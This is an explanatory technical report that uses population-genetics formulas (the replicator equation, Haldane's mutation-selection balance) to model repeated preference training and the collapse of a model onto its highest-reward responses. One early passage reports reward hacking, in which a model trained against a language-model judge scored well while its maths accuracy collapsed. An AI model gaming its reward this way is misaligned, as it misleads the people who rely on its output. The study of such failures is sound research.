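# Selection and anchoring in repeated preference training: does population genetics predict collapse?

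## What is repeated preference training, and what is mutation-selection balance?

Repeated preference training adjusts a language model in rounds. In each round, the model responds to prompts, people or other models judge which responses are better, and the developer retrains the model to make the better ones more likely. Mutation-selection balance is a result from population genetics, the mathematical study of how a population's genetic makeup changes over generations. It gives the frequency at which a harmful variant persists when mutation keeps producing it and selection keeps removing it.

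Repeated preference training resembles mutation-selection balance. Training pushes probability toward the responses with the highest reward, and many recipes add a pull back toward the initial model, meaning the model before the first round. Selection and mutation oppose each other in much the same way. If the resemblance is close enough, formulas that geneticists have used since the 1930s could predict when training ends in collapse, with nearly all probability on the highest-reward responses.

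### A model as a list of responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for any one prompt, the model is in effect a very long list of possible responses, each with a probability. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model this way, as a map from prompts to distributions over complete responses. Below, $p(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ to a given prompt.

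Reward is a number attached to a response. For a maths problem a program can compute it by checking the answer. Helpfulness and style allow no such check, so developers show judges two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual way of turning those choices into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model, in which response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability

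$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}.$$

A response whose reward is one unit higher than its competitor's wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and one whose reward is two units higher wins about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. A reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, is trained on the recorded choices to estimate $r$ and can then score responses that no person has read.

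If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of a single reward to each response can fit their preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the full table of pairwise win probabilities and treats the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

### One round of training

Training on the reward alone is risky because the reward is a stand-in for what people want, and a model can score well on it in unintended ways. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small model on school maths with another language model as the judge (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The model solved 37.5 percent of the test problems before training and 1.9 percent afterwards. When the training included a penalty for moving away from a reference model, it solved 55.5 percent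 afterwards.

That penalty usually takes the form of a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines for two distributions as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average, over responses drawn from $p$, of how much more likely each response is under $p$ than under $q$, on a log scale. If there are two possible responses, and $q$ splits its probability evenly while $p$ splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It is zero when the distributions match, and infinite if $p$ gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under $q$.

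Write $q$ for the reference model. A round then looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $\eta$ (eta) is the selection strength. A large $\eta$ means a weak penalty and a bold update. (The literature often uses the letter β here, sometimes for the penalty $1/\eta$ and sometimes for $\eta$ itself.) The problem has an exact solution:

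$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second costs nothing only when $p$ equals $p_{\text{new}}$.

So an ideal round multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a good response has probability 0.10 under the reference and reward 1, every other response has reward 0, and $\eta=1$. One round raises the good response's probability to 0.23.

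Other methods produce similar updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the recorded choices without a reward model, using a loss that includes the reference model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues study a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization, whose exact solution has the same multiplicative form but replaces reward with a response's average chance of beating the responses it is compared with. In every case the formula describes the target of a round. Actual training approaches that target through many small parameter changes, computed from a limited batch of responses, and may not reach it.

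### Fixed and moving references

A developer who runs many rounds has to decide what the reference model should be in each.

One choice is to keep it fixed at the initial model, written $p_{\text{ref}}$. If the reward and the penalty also stay the same, every round aims at the same distribution, though further rounds can bring the model closer to it. In the example above, the good response stays at 0.23 however long training goes on.

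The other choice is to refresh the reference every round, so that each update starts from the model the last one produced. The factors now pile up. Huang and colleagues give the result for $t$ exact rounds:

$$p_t(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}.$$

After five rounds the good response has probability 0.94, and after ten it has 0.9996. Equivalently, as Ackermann and colleagues put it, several rounds with a refreshed reference have the same ideal endpoint as one round against the initial model with a proportionally weaker penalty.

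Some schemes fall between a fixed reference and a fully refreshed one. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested a "hard" update, which copies the current model into the reference at set intervals, and a "soft" one, which blends a little of the current model's parameters into the reference at every step. Chen and colleagues blend the current model with the initial one. The initial model's share of such a blend is the anchor weight, $a$, which runs from 0 for a fully refreshed reference to 1 for a fixed one. The blend may average probabilities or log-probabilities, and the choice affects the comparison with mutation.

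Refreshing the reference is common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run that replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Huang and colleagues find the same method in the training of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, though their makers have not published the full procedures.

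A fixed reference is a safer constraint than a refreshed one, but it can hold back training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that over a long run the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that updates shrink toward zero, and that resetting the reference let the model keep improving. Huang and colleagues identify a deeper problem. They construct a case in which the initial model needs at most six tries, on average, to produce a best response, yet a basic training algorithm with a fixed reference first drives that response's probability down to an exponentially small value, even as average reward rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model reach the optimum is too weak to hold it near the initial model on the way. With a refreshed reference, the penalty can be strong in every round, because the model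 can move far over many rounds while making only a small, safe move in each.

Huang and colleagues call this failure "coverage collapse". The best responses almost vanish, which is close to the opposite of what collapse means in this report, where only the best responses survive. Refreshing the reference protects against coverage collapse, but it promotes the other kind when nothing pulls the model back toward the initial one.

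Refreshing the reference has helped in some experiments but not in others. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, Gorbatovski and colleagues raised the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by 8.4 percent over ordinary DPO, and by about 15 percent over two related methods. On the same kind of task, Ackermann and colleagues saw almost no gain from refreshing the reference in DPO, but large gains in reinforcement learning with a reward model, where a 1-billion-parameter model went from winning 62 percent of comparisons to 78 percent. One of the four models in that comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already won 82.5 percent with a fixed reference, gained nothing. On a broader set of instructions, refreshing did slightly worse than a fixed penalty at two of three model sizes.

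Ackermann and colleagues found that no strength of the fixed penalty they tried matched the runs with a refreshed reference, even though weakening the penalty and refreshing the reference should ideally lead to the same endpoint. They attribute this to the path that training takes through the model's parameters. The formula for $p_t$ omits that path, so the finding bears directly on any attempt to predict training from equations.

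Some work also warns against making the trained model the next reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences have distorted the model, this carries the error forward, and later rounds may amplify it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, advises keeping the reference fixed when its purpose is to preserve the initial model's abilities, and strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier instead.

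### "Reward maximizers" are responses

The formula for $p_t$ also shows that, without an anchor, each round multiplies the gap between the highest-reward responses and the rest, so in the limit only the highest-reward responses keep any probability. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the same limit for diffusion models, a different family of generators, and notes that a slowly moving reference only delays it unless something also ties the model to its starting point. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) has its own version of the result, which requires the initial model to give the highest-reward responses some probability, because multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero.

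That work calls the surviving outputs the "reward maximizing set", meaning the responses with the highest reward. In discussions of AI safety, by contrast, a "reward maximizer" often means a system that pursues reward as a goal and would, for example, look for new ways to obtain it.

Concentration on these responses is not evidence that the model seeks reward. The update would produce the same concentrated distribution in a simple table that stores one number per response and turns those numbers into probabilities. Huang and colleagues use exactly this kind of model in their constructed example. Such a table cannot represent reward, let alone seek it. Determining whether a trained model pursues reward requires examining how it behaves when circumstances change, because the shape of its output distribution cannot settle the question.

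### Haldane's balance

The simplest biological setting is an organism that carries one copy of each gene and reproduces by copying itself, as bacteria do. A *type* is one version of the gene, and its *frequency* is the share of the population that carries it. *Fitness*, $w$, measures how many offspring a carrier leaves relative to others. *Selection* is the change in frequencies caused by differences in fitness. *Mutation* is a copying error that turns one type into another. At *equilibrium* the frequencies no longer change, although individuals are still born, mutate and die.

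*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) splits a generation into two steps. Selection comes first and changes the frequency $x_j$ of type $j$ to

$$\tilde{x}_j=\frac{w_j x_j}{\bar{w}},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness of the population. (Repeated on its own, this step is the replicator equation.) Mutation then moves some of each type into others.

Consider two types, a normal one with fitness 1 and a harmful one with fitness $1-s$, where $s$ is the selective disadvantage. Let $x$ be the frequency of the harmful type. In each generation a fraction $u$ of the normal type mutates into it, and mutation in the other direction is rare enough to ignore. When $x$ is small, selection removes about $sx$ per generation and mutation adds about $u$. The two cancel when

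$$x\approx\frac{u}{s}.$$

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used this balance in 1935 to estimate a human mutation rate from the prevalence of haemophilia. It is exact in this two-type model. Average fitness is $1-sx$, so after selection the normal type has frequency $(1-x)/(1-sx)$, and mutation multiplies that by $1-u$. For the normal type to end the generation where it began, at $1-x$, the factors $1-u$ and $1-sx$ must be equal. Hence $x=u/s$, provided that $u$ is smaller than $s$. If $u$ is larger than $s$, mutation outpaces selection and the normal type dies out.

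With $u=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, the harmful type settles at a frequency of 0.1. If 100 of 1,000 individuals are of the harmful type, selection reduces them to the equivalent of 90 out of 990, a frequency of 0.091. One percent of the remaining 0.909 then mutates, which adds 0.009 and restores the frequency to 0.1. The balance is stable because a small departure from it shrinks by about 9 percent per generation, halving in seven or eight generations.

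A mutation rate of 1 percent thus sustains a harmful type at 10 percent, because weak selection removes it slowly. The calculation assumes a population so large that chance has no effect. In a finite population, frequencies also change at random because each generation is a limited sample of the last, an effect geneticists call drift.

### A dictionary to test

The proposed comparison pairs the terms as follows. Every row is a hypothesis, to be tested against the algebra and against measured training runs.

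| Preference training | Population genetics | What the match requires |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Type | Each response gains or loses probability as a unit |
| Round | Generation | Each round starts from the result of the last |
| Reward, times $\eta$ | Log-fitness | A round multiplies probability by $e^{\eta r}$ |
| Anchoring to the initial model | Mutation | The anchor returns probability to responses that selection removes |
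| Number of responses sampled per round | Population size | Sampling noise in training acts like drift |

If all the rows held, Haldane's formula would apply to preference training. A fitness of 0.9 is $e^{-0.105}$, so with $\eta=1$ a disadvantage of $s=0.1$ means a response scores 0.105 below the best one. An anchor that moved 1 percent of the best response's probability to this weaker one in every round would keep the weaker one at 10 percent indefinitely, whereas without an anchor it would disappear.

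One row can hold where another fails. The round-generation row does not apply to training with a fixed reference and an unchanging reward, because each round aims at the same target and changes do not accumulate across rounds. The first row is doubtful for any real network, because the network's responses share parameters, so an update meant for one can shift the probability of others.

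## Is a round of preference training a form of natural selection?

An exact round of preference training that starts from the current model changes response probabilities according to the equation geneticists use for selection. The match is limited to selection because such a round has no equivalent of mutation.

### One round as one generation

An exact round turns the reference $q(y)$ into $q(y)e^{\eta r(y)}/Z$. Let the reference be the current model, $q=p_t$, and write $w(y)=e^{\eta r(y)}$. The constant $Z$ is the sum of $p_t(y)\,w(y)$ over all responses, which is the average fitness $\bar w_t$. So

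$$p_{t+1}(y)=\frac{p_t(y)\,w(y)}{\bar w_t}.$$

This is the replicator equation, the selection step in Haldane's balance. Responses are the types, and each round is a generation. A response gains probability exactly when its fitness is above the current average.

The formula is also Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference as the prior belief, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the trained model as the revised belief. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, had already matched Bayes' rule to selection term by term, with the prior as the population, the likelihood as fitness and the normalizing constant as average fitness. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent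 Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) independently makes the same match and describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation.

The replicator equation is more general than Bayes' rule. As Harper notes, a type's fitness may depend on the whole population, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how probable its rivals are. Preference training can need this generality. In the method that Chen and colleagues study, a response's average win rate replaces reward. If the competing responses come from the current model, fitness changes as the model changes. The round is still a replicator step, but the evidence (the win rates) now depends on the beliefs being updated (the model's current probabilities).

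The replicator equation describes any proportional growth followed by rescaling, so many unrelated systems fit it. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* raises this as an objection to the Bayesian reading of evolution, and the same objection could be made to comparing preference training with natural selection. Responses do not reproduce as organisms do, but every theorem that follows from the equation alone still applies to them. Results that depend on anything more, such as how mutation works, need a separate argument.

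With mutation, a type's next frequency includes arrivals from other types:

$$x'_k=\frac{1}{\bar w}\sum_j Q_{jk}\,w_j\,x_j,$$

where $Q_{jk}$ is the fraction of type $j$'s offspring that are of type $k$. In an exact training round every response "breeds true", so $Q_{jk}$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Mutation would also end the Bayesian reading: *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) shows that selection combined with mutation is not a Bayesian update.

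### Rewards add up over rounds

In the formula for $t$ refreshed rounds, $p_t(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}$, comparing two responses removes the normalizing constant:

$$\log\frac{p_t(y)}{p_t(z)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}+t\eta\,\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr).$$

The log-odds between any two responses change linearly with the number of rounds, at a rate set by their difference in reward. If the reward changes between rounds, the sum of the rewards over those rounds replaces $t\,r(y)$. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses this to split a hard training problem into stages, starting with the easy comparisons.

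For example, three responses, A, B and C, have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. With $\eta=1$, their fitnesses are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.

| Round | A | B | C | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.371 | 0.575 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.511 | 0.291 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 0.466 | 0.441 | 0.092 | 4.74 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.253 | 0.020 | 6.08 |
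| 5 | 0.884 | 0.113 | 0.003 | 6.84 |
| 6 | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 7.18 |

B, the second-best response, more than doubles its share in two rounds and then loses nearly all of it. Its fitness stays at 2.72 throughout, so its share grows while the average fitness is below that value and shrinks once the average is above it. A developer who stopped after round 2 would find the model favouring B and could easily mistake that for the eventual outcome of training.

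A starts out 19 times rarer than B and overtakes it in round 3, because the log of 19 is 2.9 and the log-odds move by 1 per round. Had A started at one in a billion, it would have overtaken B in round 20. Rarity costs surprisingly little when rounds are exact. (When training relies on sampled responses, it costs far more, since a one-in-a-billion response will probably never turn up to be rewarded.)

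Huang and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let $C$ be the average number of tries the initial model needs to produce a best response, which for a single prompt is 1 divided by the initial probability of the best responses. After $t$ exact rounds, average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{\log C}{\eta t}.$$

For a single prompt, the proof uses the fact that $t$ refreshed rounds equal one round of strength $t\eta$. The model $p_t$ therefore maximizes average reward minus $\frac{1}{t\eta}$ times its KL divergence from the initial model. Restricting the initial model to its best responses gives the maximum reward and a KL divergence of exactly $\log C$, so the average reward of $p_t$ is at most $\frac{\log C}{t\eta}$ below the maximum. In the example, $C$ is 100 and the bound after five rounds is 0.92, while the actual shortfall is 0.12.

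Small errors need not ruin the result. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound, with $\log 2C$ in place of $\log C$, for $T$ rounds that each end within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

from the target. This is a demanding condition. With $C=6$ and ten rounds, it allows a divergence of about 0.000008 per round. It is sufficient rather than necessary, though, so a run that violates it may still do well.

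The straight-line rule also describes only the reward used in training. Ackermann and colleagues compared refreshed rounds with a weaker fixed penalty. Both methods received matching scores from the reward model, as predicted, but the refreshed runs reached a significantly higher true reward.

### Picking one response out of K

Some training loops have no explicit reward. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and later models can train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. The model produces $K$ candidates, a judge picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model trains only on the picks, without any rewards or rejected candidates.

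This is closer to biology than a KL-penalized round is. Candidates resemble offspring, most are discarded, and the survivors are copied into the next generation through the training data.

Zhao, Fu and Pham, in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the analysis to judges who disagree with one another. They add a random term $\varepsilon$ to the reward of each candidate. The chance that a pick is response $x$ is then $p(x)$ times a factor they call the choice kernel:

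$$H_p^K(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)+\varepsilon}}{e^{r(x)+\varepsilon}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}e^{r(X_k)+\varepsilon_k}}\right].$$

Without the $K$, the fraction is the chance that $x$ wins against $K-1$ competitors $X_k$ drawn from the model. The factor $K$ accounts for the $K$ places $x$ could occupy. If the model is flexible enough to reproduce the distribution of the picks, its next distribution is $p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_{p_t}^K(x)$.

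The kernel is therefore fitness divided by its average. With one candidate, it equals 1 and nothing changes. With two, it is twice the response's average chance of beating a random response from the model. It never exceeds $K$, the number of candidates, so a response's share can at most double in a round of pairwise picks. For this reason, Ferbach and colleagues describe small $K$ as a kind of regularization. In the example, picking from pairs raises A's share from 0.010 to 0.017 in the first round, compared with 0.053 in the table, and A passes one half in round 10 instead of round 4.

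As $K$ grows, chance matters less. The denominator divided by $K$ approaches its average, and the kernel approaches

$$H_p^\infty(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}[Q(X)]},\qquad Q(x)=e^{r(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon}\mid x].$$

If the judges agree, $Q(x)$ is $e^{r(x)}$, and the loop becomes the replicator equation with $\eta=1$. In that case, training only on the favourites has the same effect as KL-penalized training with a refreshed reference.

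Disagreement has a less obvious effect. $Q$ averages the exponentials of the rewards, and exponentials favour extremes. Suppose one response always receives a reward of 0, while another receives 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Their average rewards are equal, but their fitnesses are 1 and 1.54, so the divisive response wins. (This assumes, as Zhao, Fu and Pham do, that the random terms are independent across candidates.)

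How large does $K$ have to be? *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same picking rule with an adjustable strength, as a way to choose among a model's responses without retraining it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the ideal distribution from the one that $K$ candidates produce is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{\eta}{2}\right).$$

At $\eta=1$, 28 candidates are enough to bring this below 0.01. At $\eta=5$, the bound requires about 3,700. Gentle selection therefore approximates the replicator equation even with fairly few candidates, while strong selection may not.

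### The gain per round is the variance in fitness

Fisher's fundamental theorem, named after the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, links the speed of selection to the variation in a population. For types that copy themselves, it takes one line to prove. After a round, each response has probability $p_t w/\bar w_t$, so the new average fitness is $\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w^2]/\bar w_t$. Subtracting the old average leaves

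$$\bar w_{t+1}-\bar w_t=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(w)}{\bar w_t}.$$

Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that with unlimited candidates the gain per round is at least this large, with $Q$ as the fitness. The calculation above shows that it is in fact exactly this large. For a finite number of candidates and judges who agree, Ferbach and colleagues prove a gain of at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

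where $r_*$ is the highest reward. Once judges disagree and $K$ is finite, Zhao, Fu and Pham can show only that average fitness never falls.

In the version of the theorem in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, mutation adds a second term, which is the average effect of mutations on fitness, weighted by the parents' fitness. This term is usually negative in a well-adapted population, where most mutations are harmful. It is zero in an exact unanchored round, so average fitness cannot fall.

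The progress made in a round depends on the variance in fitness among responses, which need not be largest at the start. In the example, the first round raises average fitness by 0.59, the third by 1.59 and the sixth by 0.34. Progress is slow while nearly all responses are equally poor, fastest while good and bad responses are both common, and slow again once nearly all responses are A. A flat reward curve can therefore mean either that training has hardly begun or that it is nearly over.

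Average fitness cannot exceed the fitness of the best response, so its gains must shrink toward zero, and so must the variance in fitness. The process stops changing only when every response that still has nonzero probability has the same reward.

### Where training without an anchor ends

Ferbach and colleagues identify the resting point. Let $A$ be the set of reward maximizers and $p_0$ the initial model. If $p_0$ gives $A$ some probability, then the model converges to

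$$p_*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(A)}\ \text{ for } x \text{ in } A,\qquad p_*(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the initial model restricted to the reward maximizers. The theorem holds for any $K$ of two or more. Zhao, Fu and Pham extend it to judges who disagree. For finite $K$, their extension requires the disagreement to have the same distribution for every response. With unlimited candidates it does not require this, but $A$ is then the set of responses with the highest $Q$. They also prove that the KL divergence of $p_*$ from the model falls in every round.

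The maximizers keep their initial proportions because equal rewards give them equal factors in every round. If A in the example were two equally good phrasings, with initial probabilities of 0.006 and 0.004, they would end at 0.6 and 0.4. Collapse can therefore leave more than one response, and if a thousand responses tie for the highest reward, all thousand survive. But the tie must be exact, because the effect of any difference in reward grows with every round, so small errors in the reward can determine which responses survive.

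Maximizing average reward does not determine how a model divides probability among the highest-reward responses, because every division gives the same average. Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. One reason they give is that the spread of a model's responses shows how uncertain it is, and this information is lost if the model always gives the same response.

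Training methods differ in how they treat equally good responses. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) write three methods as replicator equations in continuous time and follow the ratio between two correct solutions. Under GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt, the ratio stays constant apart from random drift. Under DPO, the two solutions move toward equal probability. Under STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, the more common solution replaces the other. The STaR result comes from modelling training as a series of small steps in which a solution's score grows with its probability. A round that fitted the correct solutions exactly would divide all their probabilities by the same total and leave the ratio unchanged.

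Because the best responses must start with some probability, "highest reward" means the highest among responses the initial model can produce. If response A in the example had started at exactly zero, B would have taken over and would be the maximizer under the theorem. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes that refreshing the reference helps when useful responses are rare, but cannot help on prompts where they have zero probability. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the usual obstacle is a response too rare to be sampled.

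For images and other continuous outputs, the condition can fail in a subtler way. The initial model may produce outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum, yet have zero probability of reaching it exactly. Ferbach and colleagues show that average fitness still converges to its upper limit. But the model never settles on a final distribution of the kind the theorem describes, because its probability keeps concentrating in an ever smaller region near the maximum reward.

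## Does anchoring to the initial model act like mutation?

Anchoring acts like mutation if it averages probabilities, but not if it averages log-probabilities. Different training recipes produce these two kinds of average, which lead to very different final models when the anchor is weak.

As before, $w(y)$ is fitness, $\bar w_t$ its average under the current model, and $a$ the anchor weight. A mixture anchor gives

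$$p_{t+1}(y)=a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)+(1-a)\,\frac{p_t(y)\,w(y)}{\bar w_t},$$

and a KL anchor gives

$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)^{1-a}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{a}\,w(y).$$

Under the mixture anchor, a developer takes a share $a$ of each round's training data from the initial model and the rest from responses that passed selection. If the new model fits this data exactly, its distribution is the weighted average of the two sources. Under the KL anchor, each round penalizes the new model for departing from the current model, with weight $1-a$, and from the initial model, with weight $a$. A single penalty for departing from a reference model that averages the two models' log-probabilities with the same weights has the same effect.

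With $a=0$, both formulas reduce to the unanchored round. Some recipes fit neither formula exactly. For example, the "soft" update of Gorbatovski and colleagues averages the parameters of two networks. This would amount to averaging log-probabilities if the network's scores for responses were linear in its parameters, but in a real network they are only approximately linear.

### Averaging probabilities is mutation

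In the general equation for selection with mutation, $Q_{jk}$ is the fraction of type $j$'s offspring that are of type $k$. Suppose that each offspring copies its parent with probability $1-a$ and otherwise takes a type drawn at random from $p_{\text{ref}}$, whatever its parent was. Then

$$Q_{jk}=(1-a)\,\mathbf{1}[j=k]+a\,p_{\text{ref}}(k),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=k]$ is 1 if the types are the same and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the general equation gives the mixture anchor exactly, with no approximation and no assumption that $a$ is small.

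Geneticists have studied this kind of mutation since 1978, when the mathematician John Kingman proposed a model in which a mutant's fitness is independent of its parent's. According to *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (2020), he called it the "house of cards" because a mutation knocks down the biochemical structure that evolution has built up. In *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, Dereich and Mörters (2012) write the model's update as a share of new mutants plus a share of offspring selected by fitness. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham derive the same update for generative models, where the initial model supplies the mutants and each pick is made from an unlimited number of candidates.

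A biological copying error usually changes one small part of a gene, so the mutant resembles its parent. With a mixture anchor, however, a response that replaces an excellent proof is no more likely to be a good proof than any other response from the initial model. Results that depend on mutants resembling their parents therefore need separate justification.

At equilibrium, $p_{t+1}=p_t=p^*$ and the average fitness is a constant, $c$. Moving the terms in $p^*$ to one side gives

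$$p^*(y)=\frac{a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-(1-a)\,w(y)/c}.$$

The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determines $c$. Suppose the initial model gives the best responses positive probability, and let $w_{\max}$ be their fitness. Every denominator must be positive, so $c$ must exceed $(1-a)w_{\max}$. As $c$ rises from there, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity and reaches 1 at or before $c=w_{\max}$, so there is exactly one solution.

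For example, let three responses, A, B and C, have initial probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and fitnesses 4, 2 and 1. The initial average fitness is 1.6. With $a=0.5$, selection in the first round changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and averaging with the initial model gives 0.175, 0.338 and 0.488. Over many rounds, the average fitness settles at 2.328 and the probabilities at 0.355, 0.263 and 0.382. C has the lowest fitness but remains the most likely response, because each round averages in the initial model, which gives it a probability of 0.6.

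The equilibrium formula can also be written as a sum over the past:

$$p^*(y)=a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{(1-a)\,w(y)}{c}\right)^{k}.$$

The term for $k$ is the share of the population that has response $y$ and last mutated $k$ rounds ago. Dereich and Mörters use the same decomposition to study how the fittest types take over in populations that have not yet settled. In the example with $a=0.5$, the ratio in brackets is 0.86 for A and 0.21 for C. On average, a copy of A has gone through about six rounds of selection since its last mutation, and a copy of C about a quarter of a round. A persists mainly by being copied, while C persists because the anchor keeps reintroducing it.

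Haldane's formula follows when the best responses are rare in the initial model but common at equilibrium. In that case $c$ is close to $(1-a)w_{\max}$. Let $s(y)=1-w(y)/w_{\max}$ be the selective disadvantage of a weaker response. Then

$$p^*(y)\approx\frac{a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{s(y)}.$$

This is $u/s$, where $u=a\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the rate of mutation into response $y$. For $a=0.1$, the approximation gives B a share of 0.060 and C a share of 0.080. The exact shares are 0.059 and 0.080, leaving 0.861 for A. The approximation is less accurate at $a=0.5$, where it gives 0.30 and 0.40 but the exact shares are 0.263 and 0.382.

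Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that training converges to this equilibrium for any positive $a$, as long as the initial model gives the best responses some probability and fitness has a positive minimum. If the best responses have zero initial probability, the result depends on the anchor's strength. They also prove that average fitness rises in every round when training starts from the initial model.

But their explicit lower bound on that rise cannot be right for weak anchors. It puts the long-run gain in average fitness at no less than $\frac{1-a}{a}$ times the initial variance in fitness divided by the initial average. In the example, this is 0.525 for $a=0.5$, below the true gain of 0.728. For $a=0.1$ it is 4.725, which would raise average fitness to 6.3, even though no response has a fitness above 4. The bound would follow if the ratio of variance to average fitness never fell below its initial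 value, but it does once A dominates.

With a limited number of candidates, $K$, the anchor is still mutation, but selection follows the choice kernel instead of a fixed fitness. In this case, Zhao, Fu and Pham prove convergence only for $a$ above $(K-1)/K$, and leave open whether weaker anchors also lead to a stable result. If judges pick from four candidates, for example, a developer would need to take more than three quarters of the data from the initial model for the proof to apply.

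### Averaging log-probabilities discounts past selection

Under a KL anchor, the log-odds between two responses follow a simple rule. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-odds of $y$ against $z$ in round $t$, let $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ be their log-odds in the initial model, and let $\Delta=r(y)-r(z)$. Then

$$\ell_{t+1}=(1-a)\,\ell_t+a\,\ell_{\text{ref}}+\eta\Delta.$$

Each round adds $\eta\Delta$, as an unanchored round would, but first shrinks the existing gap between $\ell_t$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ by a fraction $a$. If training starts from the initial model, then after $t$ rounds

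$$\ell_t=\ell_{\text{ref}}+\eta\Delta\left[1+(1-a)+\dots+(1-a)^{t-1}\right]=\ell_{\text{ref}}+\eta\Delta\,\frac{1-(1-a)^t}{a}.$$

The latest round of selection counts in full, the one before it counts for $1-a$, the one before that for $(1-a)^2$, and so on. In the long run the weights add up to $1/a$, so

$$p^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)/a}.$$

A KL-anchored run thus ends where $1/a$ unanchored rounds would end. In the earlier six-round example, where response A started at 0.01, a KL anchor with $a=0.2$ would hold A at 0.884, its share after five unanchored rounds. The equilibrium is also the exact solution of a single round with a fixed reference and selection strength $\eta/a$. Real training may not reach the same result both ways, as Ackermann and colleagues found with refreshed references.

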